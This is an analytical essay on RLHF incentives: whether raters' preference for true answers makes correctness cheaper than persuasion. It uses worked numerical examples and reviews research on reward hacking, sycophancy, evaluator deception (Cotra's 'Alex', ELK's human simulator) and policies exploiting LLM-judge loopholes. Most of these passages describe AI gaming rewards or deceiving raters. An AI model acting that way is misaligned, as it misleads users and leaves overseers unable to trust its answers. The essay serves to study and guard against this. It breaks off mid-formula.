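# Does a truth advantage before raters make becoming correct the cheapest route to approval?

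## What does it mean for true answers to have an advantage before raters?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training then makes the model give more answers like the ones they rated highly. Developers use RLHF to make models more helpful and, they hope, more truthful. But raters can only reward answers that seem right to them. True answers probably seem right somewhat more often than false ones because they are easier to defend, and that advantage might be enough to steer a model towards the truth. However, a model can also gain approval by making its false answers more convincing.

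### How approval becomes a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as raters. It collected demonstrations of the desired answer for about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The model being trained, called the policy, then answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to raise that score.

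The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers use a reward model in place of people because human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent. It also explains why the policy moves only gradually away from the answers it already gives. PPO uses the same answers for several updates, but it offers no further gain once the probability of an answer has moved by more than a certain factor, say 20%. Developers can then collect fresh ratings on the changed policy, refine the reward model and repeat the process.

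No step in this chain measures correctness directly. A contractor who knows the subject will often prefer an answer because it is correct, but the data record only the preference, not the reason. An accepted error (a wrong answer that the rater approves) receives the same reward as a correct answer with the same approval. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, distinguishes the true reward, which developers would like to maximise, from the reward learned from human feedback, which training does maximise. The reward model also adds its own mistakes to the raters', so a policy can be rewarded for answers that the raters would have rejected.

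Developers can reward correctness directly when a computer can check the answer, for example by running code against a set of tests or comparing a sum with its known result. The problem arises in tasks that allow no such check, where training relies entirely on the judgment of a rater or an AI judge in the rater's place.

### Acceptance rates

The acceptance rate of a kind of answer is the share of such answers that raters approve. The truth advantage is the acceptance rate of true answers minus the acceptance rate of false ones. Suppose that raters look at 200 answers, half of them true:

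| Kind of answer | Answers rated | Answers approved | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| False | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Truth advantage | | | 20 points |

The numbers are invented, but they describe a plausible rater, who does better than chance but still accepts half of all wrong answers. The acceptance rate of wrong answers is also called the false positive rate. To fill in such a table, a researcher needs a way to tell true answers from false ones without relying on the raters, such as an answer key. The yes-or-no verdict is also a simplification, since OpenAI's contractors ranked answers against each other. With rankings, the corresponding figure would be how often raters rank a true answer above a false one to the same prompt.

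The 20 points depend on the answers as well as the raters. If someone replaces the false answers in the pool with more plausible false ones, raters will accept false answers more often and the truth advantage will shrink, even though the raters have not become worse at judging. During training, the policy generates the answers in the pool, so a truth advantage that researchers measure at the start may be gone by the end.

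### Three claims that are easy to run together

"True answers have an advantage" most naturally means that raters approve true answers more often than false ones on average. This doesn't imply that making an answer truer increases approval more than any other change a model can make, or that the most approved answer is true. People who find the advantage reassuring usually need a stronger claim like one of these.

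Take the best-paid change. Suppose that answers come in two styles, a bare statement and an elaborate version with confident reasoning and plenty of detail, and that the pool holds equal numbers of each:

| | Bare | Elaborate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| False | 30% | 70% | 50% |

The averages are the same as before, so the truth advantage is still 20 points. The most approved answer is the elaborate true one, at 80%. Now consider a policy that gives a bare false answer, which raters approve 30% of the time. If it corrects the answer and keeps the style, approval rises to 60%. If it keeps the error and elaborates, approval rises to 70%. Elaboration therefore gains 10 points more than correction, and it may well be easier to learn, because the same style works for every question while a correction requires the right answer to this particular one.

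After the policy has learned to elaborate every answer, correcting an answer still raises approval, but only from 70% to 80%. The gain from being correct has fallen from 30 percentage points to 10, even though the raters and their standards are the same. So even when true answers have an advantage, training can teach persuasion first and then leave only a weak incentive to learn anything else.

The claim about the most approved answer can fail on its own, even when correcting a wrong answer would raise approval more than any other change the policy can make. Suppose that every true answer has a 70% chance of approval. Of 100 false answers, 90 have a 45% chance and ten have a 95% chance because they involve something the raters reliably get wrong. The average for false answers is again 50%. A policy that gives one of the 90 ordinary wrong answers, and cannot produce one of the ten, does best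 by correcting its answer, which raises its chance of approval by 25 percentage points.

But the effect of selecting by approval depends on how strict the selection is. If we pool the 100 false answers with 100 true ones and keep the half most likely to be approved, we get the ten seductive errors and 90 true answers, so accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. If we keep only the top ten, all of them are false. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe the general pattern, in which a metric that can improve a system stops helping, or does harm, when people optimise for it too hard. Whether real training gets as far as those ten errors depends on how hard it optimises for approval and on whether the policy ever produces such answers. We can't infer either from the average acceptance rates.

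### The case for hope

On the hopeful view, false answers are harder to defend than true ones because they have to be made to fit whatever else the rater knows or can check, and each fix tends to require another invention. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) used this idea to propose debate, in which two models argue before a judge. It gives the example of a liar who must pass off a cat's green eye as a blade of grass and then cannot explain the colours around it. It argues that an image is generally more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. It also reports that, when a judge had to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels, successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, so truth could have an overall advantage while some lies remained easy to defend.

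The hopeful position does not require good raters. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published experiments on debate in 2026, points out that a judge's signal need only be informative on average for the policy to become more accurate. In the first table above, a rater who lets through half of all errors is unreliable on any single answer. Over thousands of answers, though, correct ones still receive more reward, and the rater's mistakes cancel out.

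This is a serious argument, but it holds only when raters err at random, for example because they are tired or hurried. The policy then has no pattern of errors to exploit, so training can pick up only the surplus of approval for true answers. If the errors depend on a visible feature of the answer, such as its length or confident tone, they do not cancel, and the policy can win approval by producing more of that feature. Two groups of raters might both accept 70% of true answers and 50% of false ones, yet one might train a model well and the other badly, depending on whether their errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

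### The case for worry

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, contrasts persuading someone with helping them figure out what is true. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasive strategies and keep the ones that work, because Bob's vote is easy to measure. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, since no quick measurement shows whether he has decided well. Because machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, Christiano expects it to widen the existing gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Approval is among the easiest goals to measure.

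The second part of the post bears more directly on which changes most improve a system's training performance. It concerns systems that seek influence for themselves, a broader and more alarming problem than a badly defended answer. Christiano argues that once a system is sophisticated enough, a slight increase in its influence-seeking could improve its training performance just as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. He also offers some reassurance. Because training gradually modifies policies that already work, it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking is skilful enough to improve performance. He does not claim to know how often each would happen. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections to treating the first part of his story as likely enough to worry about, but does not claim that any of them is decisive.

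Ajeya Cotra's later version of the worry, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), is more specific about raters. She imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a very capable model, Alex, on many kinds of task. Alex earns a reward when its evaluators *believe* that it answered truthfully. When they are wrong and Alex knows better, an honest answer predictably earns less than the answer they already think is true. Her example is a model controlled by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. If it discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would do better not to say so.

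Cotra's argument needs only some questions on which raters prefer the false answer. Suppose the true answer leads by 30 points of approval on 90 questions out of 100, and the false answer leads by 70 on the other ten. The average truth advantage is again 20 points, yet a model that tells the truth on the 90 and lies on the ten averages 7 points more approval than a model that is always honest. Cotra accepts that more thoughtful reviewers would correct particular mistakes, but the incentive would then shift to exploiting their remaining blind spots. Complete honesty could at best tie with the strategy of pleasing evaluators, and only if training contained no situation in which the model could recognize that dishonesty would earn more approval.

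Some researchers have replied to Cotra that honesty may be an especially simple or natural strategy, so training might settle on it even if it earns somewhat less reward. Cotra thinks it would be fragile to rely on this, because deep learning would have to be powerful enough to produce a model like Alex, yet too weak to move that model away from honesty when another strategy consistently earns more. Her reasoning seems sound for the model she describes, which knows the truth and understands its evaluators very well. It applies less directly to a model that doesn't know the answer. Such a model isn't lying in her sense, but training can still teach it to write in a way that keeps raters from noticing its mistakes.

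*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is consistent with both positions. It likens RLHF to a software executive's pay scheme that discourages error messages. Some problems disappear, while others only stop showing up on the manager's dashboard and so go unrepaired. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives experimental support for the worry. In that experiment, a model rewarded only for successful persuasion discovered shortcuts that were effective and misaligned. The training could also weaken the model's ability to detect fabricated claims. Because the experiment rewarded persuasion directly, it is better evidence that a model can find such shortcuts than that they would win under raters who favour the truth.

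Arcadia Alignment's concern is that, on questions that are hard to verify, models may become compelling faster than they become accurate. Such a model could still be improving on both counts, but a rise in approval would not by itself show whether it had become more accurate. Researchers therefore have to track accuracy and the acceptance rate of wrong answers separately during training, as Wen and colleagues did in the 2024 experiment that *The Policy Cliff* uses as its example.

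## When does becoming correct raise approval more than becoming convincing?

A policy's approval depends on how often it is right and on how raters treat its right and wrong answers. The formula that combines these follows from the definitions, and the example figures are hypothetical, so it can show the direction of the incentives but not their strength in practice.

### Approval as a weighted average

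Let p be the policy's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Let t be the acceptance rate of its true answers and f the acceptance rate of its false ones. Then:

approval = p·t + (1 − p)·f

With the same rater as before (t = 70%, f = 50%), a policy that is right half the time has an approval rate of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%.

Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises its chance of approval from f to t, so each percentage point of accuracy adds t − f points of approval. This difference is the truth advantage. Here it is 0.2, so ten points of accuracy add 2 points of approval. Making wrong answers more convincing affects only the answers that are wrong, so each point added to f raises approval by 1 − p points, where 1 − p is the error rate. Here the error rate is 0.5, so ten points add 5. General polish raises t and f equally, so ten points add 10.

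The value of persuasion for wrong answers falls as accuracy rises, because there are fewer of them left to benefit:

| Change of ten points | At 50% accuracy | At 80% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More answers correct | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Wrong answers more convincing | +5 | +2 | +1 |
| All answers more convincing | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If raising accuracy by one point is as hard as raising f, the approval rate for wrong answers, by one point, then becoming correct raises approval more than making wrong answers convincing only when the error rate is below the truth advantage. The policy therefore has to be more than 80% accurate if the truth advantage is 20 points, and more than 95% accurate if it is 5 points.

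The rule overstates the case for correctness because it leaves out polish, which raises approval more than correctness does for the same effort, whatever the accuracy. Polish is often harmless, and developers want clear writing anyway. Its effect is also limited, since in the example t can rise by only 30 points before raters approve every true answer. By then f has reached 80%, and further polish can raise approval only for false answers.

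### How each gain changes the value of the others

Suppose the policy raises f from 50% to 60% and nothing else changes. The truth advantage falls to 10 points, so ten points of accuracy now add 1 point of approval instead of 2, and becoming correct breaks even with becoming convincing at an error rate of 10% instead of 20%. Raising f another ten points, to 70%, would add as much approval as the first ten did, and greater accuracy would then add none.

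Higher accuracy likewise reduces the gain from persuasion. Raising f by ten points adds 5 points of approval at 50% accuracy but only 2 at 80%. Whichever improves first makes the other less worthwhile, so two policies with the same raters could end up with very different levels of accuracy and persuasiveness.

Becoming more convincing can also increase the reward for being right. Suppose a policy learns to set out its reasoning so that raters can follow each step. Raters recognise more of its true answers, so t rises from 70% to 90%. They find some false answers more impressive, but the visible steps expose other mistakes, so f rises only from 50% to 55%. The truth advantage is now 35 points, so ten points of accuracy add 3.5 points of approval, and correctness breaks even at an error rate of 35%. Debate is meant to widen the gap by lowering f instead. If t stayed at 70%, f would have to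 fall to 20% for correctness to break even in a policy that is wrong half the time.

### When acceptance rates stay fixed

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equivalent formula for training with an unreliable automatic checker. They find that any positive truth advantage drives the share of wrong answers towards zero. A smaller advantage slows training but doesn't change where it ends, and training with an advantage of 50 points takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. They also trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Accuracy rose when the checker accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones, and fell when it accepted wrong programs more often.

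This looks like a much weaker requirement than the break-even rule, because the policy in Rad and colleagues' analysis can only shift probability between right and wrong answers whose acceptance rates are given. It cannot make a wrong answer more acceptable, which rules out becoming convincing as an alternative to becoming correct. Rad and colleagues note that acceptance rates may drift in practice, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

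The result is still a useful corrective. Even when persuasion raises approval more than correctness does, correctness still raises it as long as the truth advantage is positive, and a policy may well improve at both. Persuasion stops accuracy from rising only if f catches up with t, or if learning one skill interferes with learning the other.

A policy can raise f by exploiting patterned mistakes but not random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, adds that the policy must produce the trigger for a mistake often enough for training to reinforce it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments in which training was delayed, stalled or collapsed, depending on the pattern of error. The truth advantage was a poor predictor of which would happen, though the patterns were artificial and the task was fairly simple.

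Grading mistakes that arise naturally may be less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks. One version of the training rewarded programs for passing the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other required them to pass a separate set of about a hundred tests per task. After 400 training steps, the main model's accuracy on new tasks differed by only 0.2 percentage points between the two versions, although the weaker tests had inflated its reward by about 8 points. Wrong programs that passed the original tests did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already produced the same ones.

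So these policies apparently did not learn to exploit the weak tests. Even so, f may have risen, because training can raise it just by removing errors that fail the tests, without the policy learning anything about persuasion. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong and the tests accept ten of those, so f is 20%. If training reduces the wrong answers to 30 and the same ten still pass, f rises to 33%. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. Persuasion is also harder with a test suite than with a person, because tone and explanation don't affect whether an answer passes.

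### When the costs differ

The break-even rule assumed that raising accuracy by a point takes as much effort as raising f by a point. If it doesn't, the two should be compared by how much approval each adds per unit of effort. In the original example, at 50% accuracy, making wrong answers more persuasive adds two and a half times as much approval per point as improving accuracy, so accuracy is the better route only if a point of it takes less than two fifths as much effort. At 90% accuracy, it is the better route if a point takes less than twice as much effort. To beat general polish, a point of accuracy has to take less than a fifth as much effort, whatever the level of accuracy.

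Being right takes knowledge of the subject, the ability to reason from it and sometimes access to a source. How difficult this is varies enormously between questions. If the model already finds the right answer in some of its attempts, training can make those attempts more frequent. Rad and colleagues point out that if it never does, there is nothing correct to reinforce. This may happen when a question is about a document the model has never seen, and better reasoning will not help much.

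Persuasion requires knowledge of the rater instead. In the hardest case, the policy would need to learn a detailed model of what a particular person knows and fails to notice. In the easiest, it would only need to pick up a habit that works on any question, such as giving long answers with plenty of references.

Training tends to correct the easiest mistakes first, so further gains in accuracy probably become harder. Meanwhile, as wrong answers become rarer, making them persuasive raises approval less. It is therefore risky to conclude that a highly accurate policy must gain approval more easily by becoming correct than by becoming convincing.

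A high average can also mislead when the errors are concentrated in hard questions. Suppose a policy is always right on 80% of questions and right half the time on the other 20%. Its overall accuracy is 90%, high enough that, by the break-even rule, becoming correct clearly raises approval more than becoming convincing. But on the hard 20%, raising f by ten points still adds more approval than raising accuracy by ten points, by a ratio of 5 to 2. This doesn't show in the overall figure because raising total accuracy by ten points would require getting every hard question right. The rule is therefore more informative when applied separately to questions of similar difficulty. Raters may well also have a smaller truth advantage on the hard ones.

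### When correctness does several jobs at once

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies how an evaluator can encourage real improvement rather than gaming. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several actions. The evaluator can observe only the features this effort produces, not the effort itself, and chooses a rule that turns those features into a score.

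Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units to each mark. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 units to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 to the homework mark alone. Cheating is the better way to raise either mark by itself. But to match one hour of study on both, the student would need 40 minutes of each kind of cheating, or 80 minutes. The teacher can make studying the best choice by balancing the weights of the two marks. If returns to effort are constant, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds will do.

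If cheating contributed 5 units an hour, the student could match an hour of study with 24 minutes of each kind of cheating, or 48 minutes in total. No rule that rewards better results could then get a rational student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that an evaluator can induce a given kind of effort exactly when the agent cannot get results at least as good from a smaller total amount of other effort. If any rule that rewards better results can induce that effort, so can one based on a weighted sum of the measured results.

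The theorem makes the hope that lies are hard to maintain more precise. A correct answer tends to do well on several checks at once, because its steps follow, its figures add up and its sources support it. A false answer may need a separate fix for each check, so becoming correct could take less effort overall even if any single check is easy to fake. But this holds only if no easy trick works on all the checks together. If a confident, detailed style makes raters trust the steps, figures and sources more, a small change in style may raise approval as much as a large gain in correctness. That trick works less well on raters who recalculate the figures and open the sources.

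Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the teacher knows how effort turns into features and can set the weights accordingly, but developers do not know exactly how raters weigh the features of an answer, and the reward model only approximates those weights. The student in their model also chooses the best available strategy, whereas training changes a policy gradually and might never reach the best one.

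The later paper *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions. Its agents may not fully understand the evaluator's rule, and they try to pass with reasonably high probability instead of always trying to raise their score. That is closer to the situation of someone facing a rater who gives a yes-or-no verdict. Once a false answer is very likely to pass, an agent gains little by replacing it with a true one.

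### When the reward misses part of the job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in order to teach what the test covers.

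In their model, the best bonus depends on how the measured work affects the unmeasured work. It equals the value of the measured work minus the value of any unmeasured work it displaces, ignoring the financial risk to the teacher. Suppose an hour of test preparation, which is measured, and an hour of other teaching, which isn't, are each worth 1. If each extra hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero. If it instead leads to an extra half hour of other teaching, the best bonus is 1.5.

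A fixed wage can be better than performance pay even when one part of the job is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder working on someone's home. The client can reward punctuality but cannot measure care, and work done without any care is worthless. In their model, any bonus for punctuality draws all the builder's attention away from care. A fixed wage avoids this if the builder is willing to do some decent work without a bonus.

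For a language model, being convincing is like the measured task, and being correct is like the unmeasured one. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage would be to train less hard on approval and rely more on the accuracy the model already has. The analogy is weaker when there is a truth advantage, because correctness then earns some reward. Correctness is completely unrewarded only when t equals f.

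Becoming correct and becoming convincing may compete for training steps or for space in an answer, as two tasks compete for a teacher's hours. But working through a problem carefully might make an answer both more accurate and more convincing, and then stronger rewards for approval would help. If the two skills do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest weakening the incentive for the rival task instead. A developer could, for instance, stop the reward model from giving higher scores for length or a confident tone.

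Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this framework to AI training. They prove that, on their assumptions, a model puts less than the ideal effort into qualities that its evaluation misses. They also observe that good formatting takes much less effort than factual accuracy. If raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing false one, the reward gives too much weight to satisfaction and the model becomes sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear.

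Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but they measure it against an ideal allocation of effort. A model could become considerably more accurate during training and still fall short of that ideal. Their proof also assumes that the model divides a finite amount of effort, so the doubt about whether correctness and persuasion really compete applies here too.

### The cost of modelling the rater

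*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives reasons to doubt that honesty is easier than deception for a model that already has the correct answer, even though deceiving someone requires working out what they will believe. In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is actually happening, using examples that people label by watching the video.

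The reporter could learn to translate the system's understanding into human terms, which the paper calls direct translation. It could instead become a human simulator, predicting what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Any mistake in the labels favours the simulator. If people answer 95 of 100 training questions correctly, the simulator can match all 100 labels while the translator matches 95. With perfect labels the two tie, and the outcome depends on which one is easier to learn. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not break the tie.

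Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising whichever reporter is more complicated. This would favour translation only while connecting human concepts to things the system already represents is simpler than modelling how people understand the world. The translator may have to grow as the system's own model becomes larger and less familiar, while the size of the simulator depends only on the human model. If the system represents a room as a collection of atoms, for example, even translating that into the number of people present could be complicated. Beyond some point, simulating the human would be simpler.

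Penalising computation looks more promising to them. The system has already worked out what is happening, so a translator can reuse that work, while the simulator has to reason from the video as a person would. They could not rule out that a hard enough training set would give the translator a lasting advantage. However, if the training questions require only inferences that are easy for a person, the simulator's extra work stays small, while translation may still come to require more computation. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's later account of proposed solutions, describes a strategy that exploits the simulator's need to model a person by looking for similarities between a reporter and another model that predicts human behaviour.

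Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider the worst case. They reject a training method if they can describe any plausible way for it to fail, so they do not estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. Their example also differs from ordinary feedback training in two ways. It assumes that the system knows the truth, which removes much of the usual difficulty of being correct, and it requires the dishonest reporter to predict human answers in detail, which is hard. A chatbot may need much less to write convincing wrong answers, perhaps only a few habits that raters reliably reward.

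## Which way of winning approval does training reinforce first?

Training can only strengthen answers that the policy already gives, so how quickly a kind of answer spreads depends on both its acceptance rate and its propensity, which is how often the policy produces it. Early in training, a policy might therefore become more convincing rather than more correct, even if correctness would win more approval in the long run.

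### Why common answers have a head start

The role of propensity is easy to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and a judge or automatic checker scores each attempt. The algorithm then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong and the judge approves one, training reinforces only that wrong attempt.

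Rad and colleagues derive an equation for GRPO which implies that correct answers spread slowly when they are rare, even with a perfect checker. A policy that is right 5% of the time gains accuracy about a twelfth as fast as one that is right half the time. When a problem has several correct solutions, their analysis predicts that the one the policy used most often at the start will eventually replace the others.

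A policy's starting propensities come from earlier training on a large body of text. If a mistake is common in that text, the policy may start out making it far more often than it gives the right answer.

### An example with three kinds of answer

The following numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is an illustration that comes from no paper. Suppose a policy gives correct answers, plausible errors and obvious errors in these proportions:

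| Kind of answer | Share of output | Acceptance rate | Acceptance minus average | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 90% | +0.6 | +0.03 |
| Plausible error | 40% | 50% | +0.2 | +0.08 |
| Obvious error | 55% | 10% | −0.2 | −0.11 |

Raters approve 90% of correct answers and about 27% of wrong ones, a very large truth advantage of 63 percentage points. Their average approval rate across all answers is 0.05 × 90% + 0.40 × 50% + 0.55 × 10% = 30%. They approve both correct answers (90%) and plausible errors (50%) more often than average, so training makes both more common.

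How strongly training reinforces each kind of answer depends on the learning rule. In the simplest rule, a plain softmax policy gradient, each kind of answer has a score (a logit), and a higher score makes that kind more likely. Each step changes the score in proportion to that kind's share of output times its acceptance rate minus the average rate. The share matters because answers that the policy gives more often produce more updates. The score for plausible errors rises by 0.08 for every 0.03 that the score for correct answers rises (last column).

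The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives a different result. Under this rule, each kind's growth rate relative to its current share depends only on the gap. Correct answers grow at a rate of 0.6 and plausible errors at 0.2, so the ratio of correct answers to plausible errors rises immediately. But 0.2 of a 40% share is more than 0.6 of a 5% share, so plausible errors initially take up more of the output that obvious errors give up.

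Under both rules, plausible errors keep spreading until average acceptance reaches 50%, their own acceptance rate. Beyond that point they do worse than average and start to decline. Following each rule from the same start gives these shares at the turning point:

| Kind of answer | Start | Turning point, replicator | Turning point, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 23% | 9% |
| Plausible error | 40% | 55% | 82% |
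| Obvious error | 55% | 23% | 9% |

Correct answers eventually take over under either rule. But if a developer using the softmax rule stopped at the turning point, approval would have risen from 30% to 50% while the policy was still wrong 91% of the time. The share of wrong answers that were accepted would also have risen, from 27% to 46%, only because most of the obvious errors had disappeared.

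Language models don't follow either rule exactly, because they have no separate score for each kind of answer, and an update that strengthens one answer also changes many others. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to the replicator equation, but their version of the equation has an extra factor that slows the growth of rare answers, as the softmax rule does.

### Why the lead may last

The reversal in this example depends on raters still approving plausible errors exactly half the time. But that 50% is an average over different plausible errors, and training also selects among them. Suppose one plausible error in ten is an elaborate one that raters approve 95% of the time, and they approve the other nine 45% of the time. The average is still 50%, and the truth advantage is still 63 points. But raters now approve the elaborate errors, which make up 4% of the output, more often than correct answers.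 Under the replicator equation, the elaborate errors grow at a rate of 0.65, compared with 0.6 for correct answers, and eventually take over.

These elaborate errors are like the ten seductive errors in the earlier selection example, except that here the policy already produces them. A policy might also learn to present all its plausible errors better. If that raised their acceptance rate to 80%, they would keep spreading until average acceptance reached 80%. Raters may also find an error easier to recognise once it appears in thousands of answers, and correct answers would then overtake it sooner.

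Some evidence suggests that accepted errors can persist. In Zhang's programming experiments, theory predicted that wrong programs accepted by weak tests would gradually disappear, but they declined in only one of the three model families. In the other two, their share stayed flat, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. A flat share is better than the spread of plausible errors in the example, but it still shows no sign of the reversal.

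### Predicting the first flaw that a policy exploits

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how propensity and acceptance combine when a language model is the judge. Such judges sometimes approve degenerate answers, which contain no solution, only something like a stray fragment or a bare claim to be correct. Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the flaw with the greatest exposure, which is propensity multiplied by false positive rate. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of approved degenerate answers in that step.

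Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a separate answer checker measured correctness. Before training, they measured how often each of seven judges approved 14 kinds of degenerate answer. The model almost never produced these answers by itself (19 times in about 175,000 attempts), so they introduced them through a short round of fine-tuning. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples, and they rotated these percentages between runs. A kind that a judge readily approved could therefore be common in one run and rare in another.

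The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the greatest exposure. The false positive rate alone would have correctly predicted the first flaw in six of those runs, and propensity alone in two. In five of the 12, the first flaw had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false positive rate.

Six further runs each used only two kinds of degenerate answer, planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In one run, the policy gave the first kind 2.13% of the time and the judge approved it 61% of the time, which comes to about 3.3 approvals per step of 256 answers. The judge approved the second kind 90% of the time, but the policy gave it only 0.59% of the time, for about 1.4 approvals per step. The first kind took hold at step 60. In another run, the rarer kind won because the judge approved it three times as often. Exposure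 correctly predicted which kind won in all six runs.

The flaw that took the lead first did not always keep it. In four of these six runs, the second flaw had a higher acceptance rate but lower exposure, and in three of those four it later replaced the first. In the fourth, the policy had stopped producing the second flaw, so the first kept its lead. This resembles the three-way example, where propensity matters most at the start and acceptance matters more later. It also suggests that correct answers can overtake errors later only if the policy is still giving them.

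#### Hard problems and accurate judges

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Early in training, the exploitable judges approved about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. A degenerate answer with a 50% acceptance rate would therefore be well above average on hard problems and below average on easy ones. GRPO also gives each approval more weight when approvals are rare, so an approved degenerate answer counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

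Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that multiplies propensity by the gap between a flaw's false positive rate and the judge's average acceptance rate, scaled for the spread of rewards. It separated the flaws that policies exploited from the rest slightly better than exposure did. Apart from the scaling, it has the same form as the softmax rule in the three-way example.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. On a test set of the policy's own answers, half of them right and half wrong, one judge had an accuracy of 97.9%, which corresponds to a truth advantage of about 96 points. Policies still exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems. They exploited another judge, with an accuracy of 93.3% and a truth advantage of about 87 points, in only one of three. The more accurate judge was more likely to approve two of the degenerate answers,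 but the accuracy test could not show this because it included only ordinary answers.

Blocking one flaw at a time had limited value. In two repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, and the policy again exploited the flaw it had exploited first. In two others, they blocked that first flaw, and the policy moved to a different one after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

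These results are weak evidence about how soon a policy would learn to argue persuasively for a wrong answer, because they concern degenerate answers that the researchers had planted, and three control runs without planted answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Models make plausible mistakes all the time without planting, but a new way of making those mistakes convincing could be as rare at first as the degenerate answers were in the untrained model. The policy was also small and had to solve only short problems with integer answers.

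#### When exploitation begins

Exposure predicts which flaw comes first under a given training procedure, but the procedure strongly affects the timing. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small models on programming problems that contained known loopholes. Across 325 runs and 33 training recipes, they recorded the step at which at least half of the policy's attempts exploited a loophole. Some policies that exploited loopholes more often at the start took longer to reach that point than policies that had rarely exploited them.

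The same starting policy could also behave very differently depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem. More attempts per problem made exploitation start earlier, probably because the policy was more likely to find the loophole by chance. Moving from easy problems to hard ones made exploitation worse. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the competing flaws were subject to the same training settings, so their relative exposure could still determine which was exploited first.

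Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that divides a policy's attempts into correct answers, exploits and everything else, much like the three-way example. It learns from a few real runs how the results of each step change the probability of each kind of attempt, including on other problems. For eight new recipes, its predictions of when exploits would typically become dominant were off by about 11%. The researchers then used it to choose an order of problems that let training continue almost twice as long before exploits became dominant.

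### When accepted errors take a growing share

A wrong answer that always passes is harder to train away than one that passes half the time. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse the first case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, using an automatic checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. They assume that it approves every correct answer, so the wrong answers it accepts earn the same reward as correct ones.

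Let q be the share of approved answers that are wrong. Each kind of answer has a gradient, which gives the small change to the policy's parameters that most quickly raises the log-probability of that kind. Call the gradients c for correct answers, e for accepted errors and r for rejected errors. As long as the policy produces all three, q grows exactly when:

(e − c)·(c − r) + q‖e − c‖² > 0

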